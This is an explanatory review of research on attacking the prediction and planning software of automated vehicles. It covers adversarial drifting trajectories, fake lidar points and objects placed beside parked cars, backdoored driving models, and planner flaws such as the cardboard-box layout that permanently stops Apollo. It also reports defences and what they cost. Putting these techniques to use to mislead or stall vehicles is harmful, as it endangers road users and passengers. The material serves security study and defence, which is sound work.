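# How likely and how harmful are malicious attacks on the prediction and planning of automated vehicles?

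## What does it mean to manipulate an automated vehicle through its prediction and planning?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. The software forecasts where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds (prediction) and uses that forecast to choose the vehicle's own manoeuvre and path (planning). Either step can go wrong by itself, but a person can also make it go wrong on purpose, for example by driving near the vehicle in a way that makes its software predict a lane change that doesn't happen.

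Research on this kind of interference is recent. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on the security of driving AI. More than 86% of them dealt with perception, the step that recognises objects in sensor data, and none dealt with prediction or planning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented what they describe as the first attack on prediction.

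How much a wrong plan matters depends partly on whether a human is still driving. The engineering society SAE defines levels of automation from 0 (none) to 5 (the system drives everywhere). At levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the car steers, brakes or does both while a human watches the road and stays responsible, as with Tesla's Autopilot. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for levels 3 to 5, where the system does the whole driving task, though only within set conditions at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, but not level 4, a person must take over when the system requests it. Waymo reports that its robotaxis, which work at level 4, have driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

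### One drifting car, step by step

Suppose an ADS is driving in the left lane of a motorway. Ahead, in the lane to its right, a car drifts a little toward the line between them and then holds its course, though its driver means to stay in lane. Zhang, Hu and colleagues limit the other car in their version of this scene to straying at most one metre from its normal path, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has about one metre of room on either side.

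Anyone can trace that metre of drift through Autoware, an open-source driving system, by reading its documentation. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, the sensors provide camera images, radar data and point clouds from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Detection turns these pixels and points into an object with a class, such as "car", and a position. Tracking gives the object an ID, follows it over time and estimates its velocity. The drift first appears in this estimate, as a small sideways speed.

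Prediction receives the tracked objects and a map of the lanes, and outputs a set of possible future paths for each object, each with a probability. (Autoware's designers count prediction as part of perception, as do many papers.) Autoware's *map_based_prediction* is a simple example. For each car, it considers whether the car will keep its lane, change left or change right. It predicts a change to the left when the car's centre is close enough to the left boundary of its lane and the car has recently moved far enough toward that boundary. The developers chose default thresholds that catch a real lane change about one second before the car crosses the line. Stricter thresholds would miss some lane changes, and looser ones would produce many false alarms. The tuning example in the documentation plots only 15 data points, all from one environment.

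Other predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic to predict future movement from past movement. The ones that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested use two to three seconds of past positions to predict the next three to six seconds. They have no hand-written threshold, but a sideways drift can still shift their predictions toward a lane change.

Planning uses the predicted paths, the map, the route, the traffic lights and the vehicle's own position to produce a trajectory. Autoware's *Planning component design* defines this as a list of points about 0.1 seconds apart, each with a desired position, velocity and acceleration. Because the forecast now has a car entering the lane, the planned velocities are lower. Autoware's design includes a validation step after the planning modules to maintain a baseline of safety even if someone swaps a module. Control then turns the trajectory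 into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The vehicle slows down for a car that is actually going straight on, and on a motorway another vehicle may hit it from behind.

Every measurement in this story was correct, including the tracker's measurement of the car's drift. The only error was inferring from the drift that the driver intended to cut in. The planner worked as designed, since it should yield to a car that is about to cut in. Researchers call a path that exploits this kind of error an adversarial trajectory. A real car can drive such a path, and it leads a vehicle observing it to predict wrongly.

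### When one network does all of it

In a chain of separate modules, an engineer can look up the false forecast afterwards and see which car it concerned. This isn't possible in an end-to-end driving model, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes such a network as having no explicit perception or planning modules, and warns that this makes it hard to debug and validate. The drifting car can still slow the vehicle down, but nobody can identify the forecast that caused it. An attacker also only has to change the path the network outputs, rather than produce a particular false forecast.

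Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that end-to-end designs were used only for demonstration. By 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues saw them becoming predominant in planning. Many current systems fall between modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that represents objects and road elements explicitly, so engineers can check them, but uses one decoder both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the vehicle's own trajectories. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, this is close to how Tesla and Wayve describe their systems.

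Waymo also runs a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits, traffic law and the risk of collision. This layer should help against a trajectory that leads into another car, but it may help little in the drifting-car scene, because a needless slowdown can pass all of those checks.

With driver assistance, the human driver is another safeguard and can press the accelerator when the car brakes for nothing. How well this works depends on whether the driver is paying attention and has a second or two to react. At level 3 this safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the person takes over on request, and a confident but wrong prediction gives the system no reason to issue a request.

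### Four routes to a wrong plan

The drifting car is an example of manipulation through behaviour on the road. It affects prediction directly, since every earlier step works correctly. Pedestrians can do this too. Autoware's predictor assumes that a pedestrian who moves toward a crosswalk, or stops near one, intends to cross, and it adds a path across the road. It does the same for someone waiting at the kerb for a friend. A person can also affect planning alone by standing in front of the vehicle. The vehicle then forecasts correctly and is right to wait, but it cannot continue its trip until the person moves.

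An attacker can also place objects or signals where the sensors will pick them up. Shen and colleagues distinguish changes to the physical scene, such as a patterned sticker or an oddly shaped object, from signals aimed at a sensor, such as laser pulses that add false points to a lidar scan or fake satellite signals that shift the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Most of these attacks affect planning through perception or localization. But if the attacker places a real cardboard box at the roadside, the perception system can detect it correctly, and any weakness lies in how the planner responds.

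An attack on a sensor changes the vehicle's behaviour only if its effect carries through the later stages of processing, and prediction can help it do so. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, examines false lidar points that imitate a car. To cause hard braking by themselves, the points must appear very close to the vehicle, and faking an object within five metres remains difficult against modern sensors. According to the survey, a false car moving steadily at medium range is more feasible. Tracking gives it a velocity, prediction extends its movement into the vehicle's path, and the planner brakes for the predicted conflict. The later stages can also stop the attack. Camera data may outweigh the false points, or the false car may appear in too few frames for the tracker to keep it. Because a component's wrong output does not always lead to a wrong plan, *A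 Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) follows each attack from the altered input to the failure of the whole vehicle.

Someone with access to the training process can alter the model before deployment, for example by tampering with the training data, which is called poisoning. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that if poisoning makes the model worse overall, the developer will probably notice and not deploy it. They worry more about a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger occurs, because the model performs well in every test that lacks the trigger. A backdoor in a predictor, a planner or an end-to-end model affects the plan directly, while one in an object detector affects it only through the later stages that use the detections. The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the vehicle later. In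 one attack that Shen and colleagues list, the trigger was an image on a roadside billboard.

The remaining route is to break into the vehicle's software, over a network or by planting malicious code. An intruder who can change the messages between components can overwrite a predicted path or the trajectory itself. One who can change only sensor data must still fool the software that processes it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) classifies these attacks slightly differently, separating manipulation of the software pipeline from disruption of the network. An intruder with enough access can apply the brakes directly, and prediction then no longer matters. Such intrusions are a conventional computer security problem and call for conventional defences, which do nothing about the drifting car because it never touches the vehicle's computers.

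### Attack or ordinary failure

An attack here is a deliberate act meant to make the vehicle plan wrongly. An ordinary failure is a harmful error that nobody intended, whether it comes from a broken part, a software fault or a situation the system handles badly. A driver who drifts toward the lane line because they are tired can cause the same false prediction and braking as one who does it on purpose, and the vehicle's logs might look identical. The two cases differ in the driver's intention, which no sensor records, so attacks of this kind are hard to count.

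Misleading the vehicle on purpose counts as an attack, even if the attacker doesn't want to hurt anyone. A teenager who tricks a robotaxi into stopping as a joke has attacked it. On a strict reading, a commuter who pretends to change lanes because robotaxis always give way has too.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues apply the distinction to testing. They separate benign accuracy, which is how well a model performs without interference, from adversarial accuracy, which is how well it performs with it. Benign accuracy can still be poor in unfamiliar weather or traffic. They also report that many engineers regard adversarial inputs as a performance problem more than a security problem. This view is defensible for prediction insofar as a predictor that overreacts less to drift will do better with both tired drivers and attackers, but not once the attacker chooses the circumstances.

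### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm follows if an attack or failure succeeds. Likelihood is how probable it is that someone tries an attack and succeeds in a given period. Risk combines the two. In its simplest form, for one kind of attack over one year:

risk = expected number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

Multiplying the first two factors gives the expected number of successful attacks, which for rare events is nearly the same as the probability of at least one. Experiments can measure the second factor, the success rate, but not the number of attempts. An attack can work nine times out of ten in simulation even if no one wants to carry it out. Vehicle security standards therefore rate attack feasibility, meaning how easy an attack is, instead of estimating a probability.

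The calculations that engineers use for random faults also fail when there is an attacker. In an invented example, a predictor wrongly forecasts a lane change in one encounter out of 10,000, and in one encounter out of 100 a lorry is following too closely for sudden braking to be safe. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. An attacker who can see the lorry can wait for it, which removes the factor of 100. If the attacker has also found a path that reliably triggers the error, that removes most of the factor of 10,000.

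Zhang, Hu and colleagues make a related criticism of the usual scores for predictors, which average the error over a test set, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Having found it, the attacker can reuse it, perhaps on every vehicle that runs the same software. That would be a correlated failure, in which many vehicles fail from one cause.

Still, random faults turn up over millions of miles without anyone intending them, while an attack on the road needs a person who wants it to happen, is in the right place, and will drive close to a vehicle covered in cameras. A million miles without incident are good evidence about random faults, but much weaker evidence about what such people will do after somebody posts a working trick online.

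### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, while in a black-box attack they can observe only its outputs or the vehicle's behaviour. Shen and colleagues add a gray-box category for partial knowledge. Of the attacks they surveyed, 66.7% were white-box, 24.1% gray-box and 9.3% black-box. Waymo also warns of "black box" failures in end-to-end models, but it means that its own engineers cannot see how the model reached a decision.

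The attack method depends on how much the attacker knows about the prediction model. With full access to the model, Zhang, Hu and colleagues calculate how to shift the other car's positions to increase the prediction error, shrink the shift until it fits the limits of normal driving, and repeat. Without access to the model's internals, they start from ten candidate paths, score each by the error it causes, and move the candidates toward the best ones found so far. This black-box method still assumes that the attacker can query the predictor as often as needed. A stranger on the motorway cannot do this and learns only whether the vehicle braked. The usual workaround is a transfer attack, in which the attacker develops the path against their own model and hopes that the vehicle's model makes the same mistake.

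Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the AI in production vehicles to be proprietary, and so a black box to attackers unless someone leaks it. Autoware is an exception because its code is public. The researchers still want independent auditors to have confidential white-box access, so that audits cover the worst-case attacker. A success rate from a white-box test likewise indicates how bad attacks could get if the design leaked, and it probably overstates what an attacker without access to the design could do.

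## How can another road user mislead a vehicle's prediction?

A predictor relies mainly on where a car has just been, so the car's driver has some control over the forecast. Even with the simplest predictor, a small movement can change the forecast a lot.

### A drift of 20 centimetres

Suppose an ADS measures a neighbouring car's sideways speed over the past half second and assumes that the car will keep that speed for the next three seconds. The car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre-wide lane, with 0.85 metres of room on each side. It then drifts 0.2 metres to the left in 0.5 seconds, a sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second.

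At that speed, the car would move another 1.2 metres left in three seconds. The forecast therefore puts its centre 1.4 metres left of the middle of the lane and its left side, 0.9 metres further out, at 2.3 metres. The lane line is at 1.75 metres, so the car would be 0.55 metres over it, although it has so far used less than a quarter of the room on that side.

For this kind of predictor,

predicted offset = drift × (1 + forecast time ÷ measuring time)

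and with three seconds and half a second the multiplier is 7. A longer measuring time makes the forecast calmer. If the ADS measured over two seconds, the same drift would count as 0.1 metres per second, the predicted offset would be 0.5 metres, and the car would stay in its lane. But the ADS would then also be slower to notice a car that really was moving over. Defences against these attacks keep running into this trade-off.

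### Searching for the worst path

Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. They take a path that a car drove in recorded traffic and look for the small change that makes the forecast as wrong as possible:

choose the shifts δ that maximise error( f(H + δ), F )

H is the car's recent positions, δ is the shift at each position, f is the predictor, and F is the path the car actually drives next. The adversarial trajectory is H + δ. To rule out unrealistic motion, such as a car jumping ten metres sideways, the trajectory must stay within the one-metre limit on straying, and its speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of their averages in recorded traffic.

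These limits depend heavily on the dataset used to calculate them. To drift 0.2 metres from a straight course in half a second, a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least 1.6 m/s². The limit that Zhang and colleagues calculated from Apolloscape, a dataset of city driving, is 1.9 m/s², which allows the drift. The limits for nuScenes, another city dataset, and NGSIM, a motorway dataset, are 0.94 and 0.62 m/s², which rule it out.

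The "error" in the formula also needs a definition. Most researchers use two. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast position and the actual position, averaged over all the future time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step only. If d₁ to dₙ are the distances at each step,

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

FDE = dₙ

If the car in the example holds its new line after the drift, the forecast error grows by 0.2 metres every half second and reaches 1.2 metres after three seconds. Measured at half-second steps, the average error (ADE) is 0.7 metres and the final error (FDE) is 1.2 metres.

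Neither measure accounts for the direction of the error, which matters a great deal to an attacker. An attacker needs an error toward the ADS's lane to fake a cut-in and an error to the rear to fake braking. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear separately.

ADE and FDE also don't account for whether an error matters to the ADS. A three-metre error in the forecast for a car far behind may change nothing, while a half-metre error for the car alongside may make the ADS brake. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses planning-aware versions of the measures. These calculate how much a small change in each forecast would change the cost of the vehicle's plan (a partial derivative) and give more weight to errors where that effect is larger. They still only estimate the effect on driving, because calculating them doesn't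 require a planner to respond to the forecast.

### What neural networks do with the same drift

Anyone can work out the worst drift for the straight-line predictor by hand, but finding it for a learned predictor takes a computer search, because its response to a drift depends on the whole history and the surroundings.

Prediction networks also differ in how much an attack affects them. FQA, one of the three networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked, forecasts mainly from a car's last two positions, so it behaves a bit like the straight-line rule, and shifts earlier in the history hardly affect it. Trajectron++ uses more information, including speed and acceleration. It was the most accurate of the three on normal driving in all three datasets, but under attack FQA was more accurate than Trajectron++ on two of them. The extra inputs all come from the same positions, so an attacker who shifts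 one position distorts several inputs at once.

Many networks also model how road users affect each other. AgentFormer, which Cao and colleagues attacked, lets one car's position at one moment influence the forecast for another car at a later moment. An adversarial trajectory can therefore change the forecast for a third car whose driver is doing nothing unusual, but the effect on the forecast for the attacker's own car was larger.

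The rest of the traffic matters little to the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues deleted half or all of the other road users, the error under attack stayed about the same. In another test, the attacker had to guess where everyone else would be over the next three seconds, and the attack still kept 95% of its effect.

### From a wrong forecast to hard braking

Zhang and colleagues tested FQA, Trajectron++ and a third network, GRIP++, on 100 scenes from each dataset. An attacker with full knowledge of the model raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. In 62% of attacks, the average deviation in the chosen direction was more than 1.85 metres, or half the width of a lane. The researchers assume that the ADS is likely to drive differently beyond that point. When they cut the permitted shift from one metre to 0.2 metres, the size of the drift in the worked example, ADE on Apolloscape still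 rose by 86%, and 27% of the deviations were above 1.85 metres.

The percentage increases in error are smaller where the predictor was already inaccurate. On the motorway data, FQA's average error was 5.44 metres without an attack and 7.05 metres with one.

A single bad forecast may also be too brief to matter, since an ADS makes a new one several times a second. To sustain the error, the attacker has to follow one path that misleads every forecast. On Apolloscape, an attack on a single forecast raised ADE by 239%, while one that lasted three seconds raised it by 142%. The share of deviations above half a lane was 54% for the single-forecast attack and 22% for the longer one.

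Even so, a three-second attack was enough to cause hard braking in one of their scenes. A car beside the ADS shifted its path by at most 0.5 metres, and the average forecast error toward the ADS's lane grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the ADS would respond by decelerating at 12 m/s², which is full braking for most road cars. The error was well below the half-lane threshold of 1.85 metres, which suggests that counting only deviations above that threshold misses some attacks that matter. Zhang and colleagues also made the complete Apollo 6.0 software brake for a false lane change in a driving simulator, but they did not test this on a road.

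An attacker can also mislead the prediction by varying speed. In another scene from the same study, a car about ten metres ahead did this while staying in its lane. At one point its forecast path became half as long, as if the car were about to brake, and the ADS planned to slow down.

### Whether a car could drive these paths

An attack of this kind is only a threat if a real car can follow the path, and later researchers found that many of the published paths could not be followed. This is because predictors receive positions as a series of separate points, and widely spaced points can hide a manoeuvre that no car could make. Suppose an attacker moves one point 0.2 metres sideways. If the points are 0.1 seconds apart, the car would need a sideways acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity, to pass through it. If they are half a second apart, the same shift appears to need only 1.6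 m/s².

Cao and colleagues avoid this by changing the acceleration and steering instead of the positions. They first reconstruct a dense path between the recorded points, then search for the changes to these inputs that most increase the error, and calculate the resulting path with a simple model of how a car moves. When they ran the original attack by Zhang and colleagues on nuScenes, roughly one path in ten required impossible steering. With corrected physical limits, the attack raised AgentFormer's ADE only from 1.83 metres to 1.88 metres.

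Their own attack, which assumes full knowledge of the model, raised ADE to 3.39 metres in the same test. Across the models, they report increases of more than 50% on the ordinary measures and 37% on the planning-aware ones. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 of the paths and, on average, judged about two to break traffic rules.

Cao and colleagues also had two planners drive using the false forecasts in 150 recorded scenes. When the vehicle followed one six-second plan without updating it, a rule-based planner collided in 26 scenes and a more flexible planner in 10. When the vehicle planned again every half second, as a real ADS would, collisions fell to 12 and 7. The flexible planner also left the road in 23 scenes even with replanning. These numbers are hard to interpret because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and so could not brake or swerve, and because Cao and colleagues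 do not report how often the same planners crashed in these scenes without an attack.

In one variant of the attack, the car had to finish its manoeuvre in its original position and at its original speed, and ADE rose to only 2.23 metres instead of 3.39. Much of the effect therefore came from changing the car's position and speed at the moment of the forecast. But a car that is in a different place and heading in a different direction may well take a different path afterwards. If researchers compare the forecast with the car's original path, they may count a correct forecast as an error.

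Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) fix this by also requiring that the car can still complete its original manoeuvre. They attacked Trajectron++ with full knowledge of the model, using 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. Without an attack, ADE was 0.115 metres, which is small because the forecasts reached only 1.2 seconds ahead. Shifting positions freely raised it to 4.045 metres, and the method of Zhang and colleagues raised it to 3.073 metres, but both produced paths with average accelerations above 30 m/s² and turns tighter than any car can make. Changing only the acceleration and steering raised ADE to 1.030 metres, and adding the requirement about the original manoeuvre reduced that to 0.250 metres.

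That last number somewhat understates what a drivable attack could do. When the search aimed at the final position instead of the average, ADE reached 0.581 metres under the same restrictions, five times the normal error. The comparison also puts Zhang and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because the method takes its limits from the dataset, and this dataset included several collisions with extreme accelerations, which made the limits very loose. Still, two research groups using different data found that most of the original attack's effect disappears once the car's motion has to be physically possible, and that a smaller effect remains when the attacker searches over pedal and steering inputs.

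Other researchers have tried to make the paths look more like ordinary driving, so that software that watches for dangerous drivers does not flag them. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (*ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*, 2024) measures the car's movement along and across the road and includes the limits on driving in the optimisation. The attack succeeded more than 87% of the time on two widely used predictors and two datasets, and it made a vehicle brake hard in a production-grade simulator.

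Bai, Tian and colleagues, in *EL-Attack* (2025), trained a neural network to generate misleading paths. The network compresses a path into a few numbers that describe its spacing in traffic, its turning direction and its other features, changes those numbers slightly, and converts them back into a path. Because the network learned from real traffic, its paths tend to resemble real driving. The attack searches for changes that draw the forecast toward a point in the lane just ahead of the ADS, which requires knowing where the ADS will drive. Bai and colleagues trained the network with access to a predictor called VectorNet, and the attack succeeded against VectorNet in 89.2% of 250 tests. Its success rate was 87.6% against a second predictor, TNT, and 41.6% against Traj-LLM, which is built on a large language model.

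Bai and colleagues' comparison with older attacks needs some care, because three pairs of errors they list for those attacks on VectorNet and TNT are identical, to the centimetre, to ones that Cao and colleagues published for different predictors on a different dataset. But their tests also came closer to real driving than most. They ran TNT with Autoware in a real vehicle, while the attacking cars were simulated. On a straight road, the vehicle predicted a U-turn and made an emergency stop, and on a curve it broke traffic rules and got stuck. They don't report how many attempts this took, and a real attacker would have to drive the path physically and have the vehicle's sensors and tracking pick it up.

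### Hiding a real manoeuvre

An attacker can also hide a real manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues built a scene in which a car moves into the ADS's lane along a path that makes the ADS predict it will go straight on. The ADS recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it would have without the attack. At 100 km/h, a vehicle covers about 70 metres in that time.

Schumann and colleagues searched for paths that end in a crash while the forecast still shows a safe turn, which they call a "false negative collision" attack. When the search was limited to paths a car could drive, 72% of the left-turning cars ended up on a collision course with the oncoming automated vehicle. The largest shift in each car's earlier positions averaged about seven centimetres. The model's forecasts were about as close to the original, harmless turn as they had been without the attack.

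This may not be a weakness of the predictor. If a car drives almost exactly like one making a safe turn and then steers into oncoming traffic, its earlier motion gives very little warning, and a human driver would be surprised too. The attacker also has to crash their own car. The experiment didn't include a planner, so it doesn't show whether an ADS could have braked or swerved in the last 1.2 seconds. Faking a lane change is much less risky for the attacker, and it exploits a mistake the ADS makes about an ordinary-looking drift.

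### Attacks without the model's internals

An attacker without the predictor's code and parameters can try a transfer attack, which uses a path made to mislead one model against another. When Zhang and colleagues transferred paths between their three networks, 90% of the paths increased the other model's error, but often not by much. On FQA, a transferred path caused 61% to 65% of the error it caused on the model it was made for. On Trajectron++, it caused only about 16%. Cao and colleagues measured much better transfer, at least 77%, between versions of the same network with and without map data. An attacker who knows which kind of network a company uses therefore has a large advantage over one who has to guess.

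An attacker can instead query the target model. In *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker only needs to find out whether each path misleads the predictor. The attacker starts with a large change that does, then repeatedly moves the path a little closer to normal driving, keeping each change only if the path still misleads the predictor. In one example, the difference from the original path fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 metres after 24 queries and 0.29 metres after 2,007.

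Li and colleagues tested this on GRIP++ and Trajectron++, with 1,000 queries per scene. They counted an attack as successful if a car could physically drive the path and the forecast was wrong by an average of more than two metres sideways or three metres lengthwise. Between 41% and 81% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and dataset. A separate version, designed to make forecasts less accurate in general, multiplied the average displacement error (ADE) by 1.9 to 4.2.

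The yes-or-no answer is harder to get than it sounds, however, because it comes from comparing the model's predicted path with the car's actual one, which a stranger on the road cannot do. An attacker who relied on the ADS's braking instead would have to recreate the same traffic situation for each of a thousand tries. The method is realistic for someone who has bought or borrowed a vehicle with the same software and can run the predictor on a test bench.

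### Objects beside a parked car

Driving a calculated path to within a few centimetres is difficult, so some researchers leave the car parked. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach, according to *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025). The attacker places small objects, such as pieces of cardboard, near a parked car. The lidar picks up points from both the objects and the car, and the perception software draws its box around the car slightly in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. When the error changes from one scan to the next, the tracker records movement. The predictor then forecasts that the parked car is pulling out, and the ADS brakes or steers away.

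Unlike the drifting-car attack, this one corrupts the measurements themselves, so the attacker searches in two steps. The attacker first calculates which errors in the tracked position and heading would most shift the forecast toward the ADS's path, then looks for object positions that cause those errors. Both steps assume access to the models in the ADS.

Lou and colleagues' attack targeted only the most recent lidar scan, which made it sensitive to the ADS's exact position. When Yu and colleagues retested it with the ADS 0.1 metres from the expected position, it no longer worked. Yu and colleagues' own version spreads the errors over five consecutive scans and still worked when the ADS was up to a metre from the expected position.

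Yu and colleagues ran both attacks on 50 hand-picked nuScenes scenes with a planner in the loop. Their attack moved the planned path by 2.4 metres on average, twice as far as the attack by Lou and colleagues. The "collision rate", which counts overlaps between calculated paths rather than crashes, was 64% for their attack and 42% for the older one. Choosing the most effective of many random object placements gave 27%, so some clutter near a parked car could cause the same kind of error without an attacker. When they transferred the object positions to AgentFormer, the rates were 26% for their attack and 28% for the older one, a difference of one scene.

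### How far each study followed the error

Several of these studies stop at the forecast, and the ones that continue use very different substitutes for a vehicle in traffic.

| Study | Predictors attacked | Attacker's knowledge | Planner in the loop | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GRIP++, FQA, Trajectron++, Apollo 6.0 | Full access, or queries only | Yes, in case studies and a simulator | Hard braking |
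| Cao and colleagues | AgentFormer, Trajectron++ | Full access | Yes, two planners on recorded scenes | Simulated collisions and leaving the road |
| *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* | Two widely used models | Optimisation against the model, with transfer to others | Yes, in a simulator | Hard braking |
| Schumann and colleagues | Trajectron++ | Full access | No | Wrong forecasts, including missed collision courses |
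| Bai and colleagues | VectorNet, TNT, Traj-LLM | Full access to VectorNet, then transfer | Yes, a real vehicle with simulated attackers | Emergency stop, vehicle stuck |
| Li and colleagues | GRIP++, Trajectron++ | Queries only | No | Wrong forecasts |
| Yu and colleagues | The predictor used by Lou and colleagues, AgentFormer | Full access, then transfer | Yes, on recorded scenes | Changed plans and overlapping paths |

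None of these results involved a collision between real vehicles. In the tests that included a planner, the most common outcome was hard braking, and how dangerous that is depends on the traffic behind.

### What the tested defences cost

Vehicles on adversarial trajectories tend to speed up and slow down more often than in normal driving, and Zhang and colleagues built their defences on this pattern. For data augmentation, they added random but drivable disturbances to the training data so that the predictor learned not to overreact to them. For smoothing, they averaged each position with the ones just before and after it. They assumed that the attacker knew about the defence and had adapted to it, so their results are more credible than if the attacker had been unprepared.

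Training with both methods reduced the error under attack by 26% and increased the error in normal driving by 11%. Smoothing every path when the predictor was in use, without retraining it, reduced the error under attack by only 13% and increased the normal error by 28%. Smoothing only the paths that a detector flagged as suspicious reduced the error under attack by 12% and increased the normal error by 6%. The detector caught 88% of adversarial paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones, so nearly every alarm would be false on a road where hardly anyone attacks.

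In the hard-braking scene, the combined training reduced the required deceleration from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still firm braking. The training didn't help in the scene with the hidden lane change, because the attacker's path was already smooth.

Cao and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the predictor learns from attacks generated against it. Training lowered AgentFormer's miss rate, the share of forecasts that are wrong by more than a set distance, from 44.0% to 36.4% under attack, but raised it from 28.2% to 35.1% in normal driving. It would therefore reduce the total number of misses only if more than about 48% of all forecasts were made under attack. A miss under attack can be more harmful, since an attacker can choose the moment when it does most damage, but the 48% threshold is so high that this defence is hard to justify on these numbers.

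Cao and colleagues also tried a gentler variant, adding drivable paths to the training data that deviated in random directions instead of the most damaging ones. This lowered AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) in normal driving from 1.83 to 1.69 metres, but they did not report how this model performed under attack.

Map data also avoids the trade-off. An attacker can't change the lanes, so a predictor that uses a map depends less on the car movements the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues found that a map reduced Trajectron++'s ADE by 22% in normal driving and 31% under attack. In Li and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, a map cut the attack's success rate on the same predictor from 78% to 41%.

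## How can the planner be made to stop, swerve or obey a false instruction?

The vehicle can plan badly even when every forecast is correct. The planner's safety margins may be too wide for the road, a model may treat words in the scene as a command, or someone may have tampered with the model during training.

### A clear lane that counts as blocked

Companies have good reason to make planners cautious, because a fatal crash can end a business, while a needless stop usually wastes only a few minutes. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which this caution stops the vehicle from doing its job. They call this semantic denial of service. The vehicle brakes hard, stops for good, or gives up a turn or lane change that it needs to reach its destination, even though its software is running without error. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the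 attacker overloads or crashes the computer.

Wan and colleagues allowed the attacker to use only objects and road users that should not affect how the vehicle drives, such as rubbish beside the road, a parked bicycle, a pedestrian walking away or a car keeping to its own lane. This excludes putting a box in front of the vehicle, because the vehicle should stop for it. The attacker does not tamper with the vehicle's sensors or software.

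One flaw they found is in the Apollo 5.0 code that checks whether a lane has room for the vehicle. The code starts with the full width of the lane. If a stationary object is near the lane, even outside it, the code keeps a strip 0.4 metres wide clear beside the object. It then compares the remaining width with the vehicle's width, 2.11 metres by default, and counts the lane as blocked if the vehicle doesn't fit.

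Now suppose that a cardboard box stands just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, which is the minimum width that the researchers use for urban lanes:

usable width = 2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres

That is less than 2.11 metres, so the planner stops the vehicle, even though the lane is empty and the vehicle would have almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side. If the road has only one lane, the vehicle remains stopped.

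By the same calculation, objects outside the lines can't block a vehicle under Apollo's rule if the lane is wider than 2.91 metres, as many lanes are. Autoware's planner had a much larger margin of 1.2 metres, and Wan and colleagues calculate that this makes lanes up to 4.35 metres wide vulnerable. In a 2.7-metre lane, each box could stand more than 80 centimetres outside the line and still block the vehicle. When they tried this in a simulator, the vehicle stopped about ten metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. They confirmed from the code that it would never move on.

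### Searching for needless stops

Wan and colleagues found these flaws with PlanFuzz, a fuzzer they built. A fuzzer runs other software on many generated inputs and looks for failures. Ordinary fuzzers look for software crashes, which are easy to recognise, but recognising a needless stop requires a rule about when the vehicle should keep going.

The researchers wrote such rules for eight driving situations, including following a lane, changing lanes, passing an intersection and parking. They based the rules on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. Each rule, which they call a planning invariant, specifies the situation, the objects that may be present and what the vehicle should do. For example, a vehicle following a lane should keep driving if every stationary object is off the road.

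PlanFuzz takes a moment from a recorded simulator drive and adds objects in random places. If an object breaks the rule, for instance by overlapping the lane, the tool moves it to a permitted place, so any stop that follows is needless by definition. PlanFuzz also gives the planner the exact position and size of every object, so sensor errors can't cause a stop.

PlanFuzz then chooses which scenes to develop further. The planner's decision is little help, because it stays at "drive" until it changes to "stop", so the tool reads the values that the planner's code compares to reach that decision. In the lane example, the vehicle drives on with a usable width of either 2.6 or 2.2 metres, but 2.2 metres is closer to a stop. The tool keeps the scenes that came closest to a stop, changes and combines them, and repeats the process.

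Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14, an older generation of Autoware than the one in the drifting-car example. They found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine can stop the vehicle permanently, one can keep it from ever making a needed lane change, and one causes an emergency stop. The flaws in Apollo 5.0 were also in 6.0, the newest version at the time.

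When PlanFuzz started from suitable scenes, it took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of these flaws in 24 hours. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, so it is much more useful to developers than to outsiders. But outsiders can exploit a known flaw without the code, and they can discover one by seeing a vehicle stop beside some rubbish.

### Bicycles, queues and pedestrians

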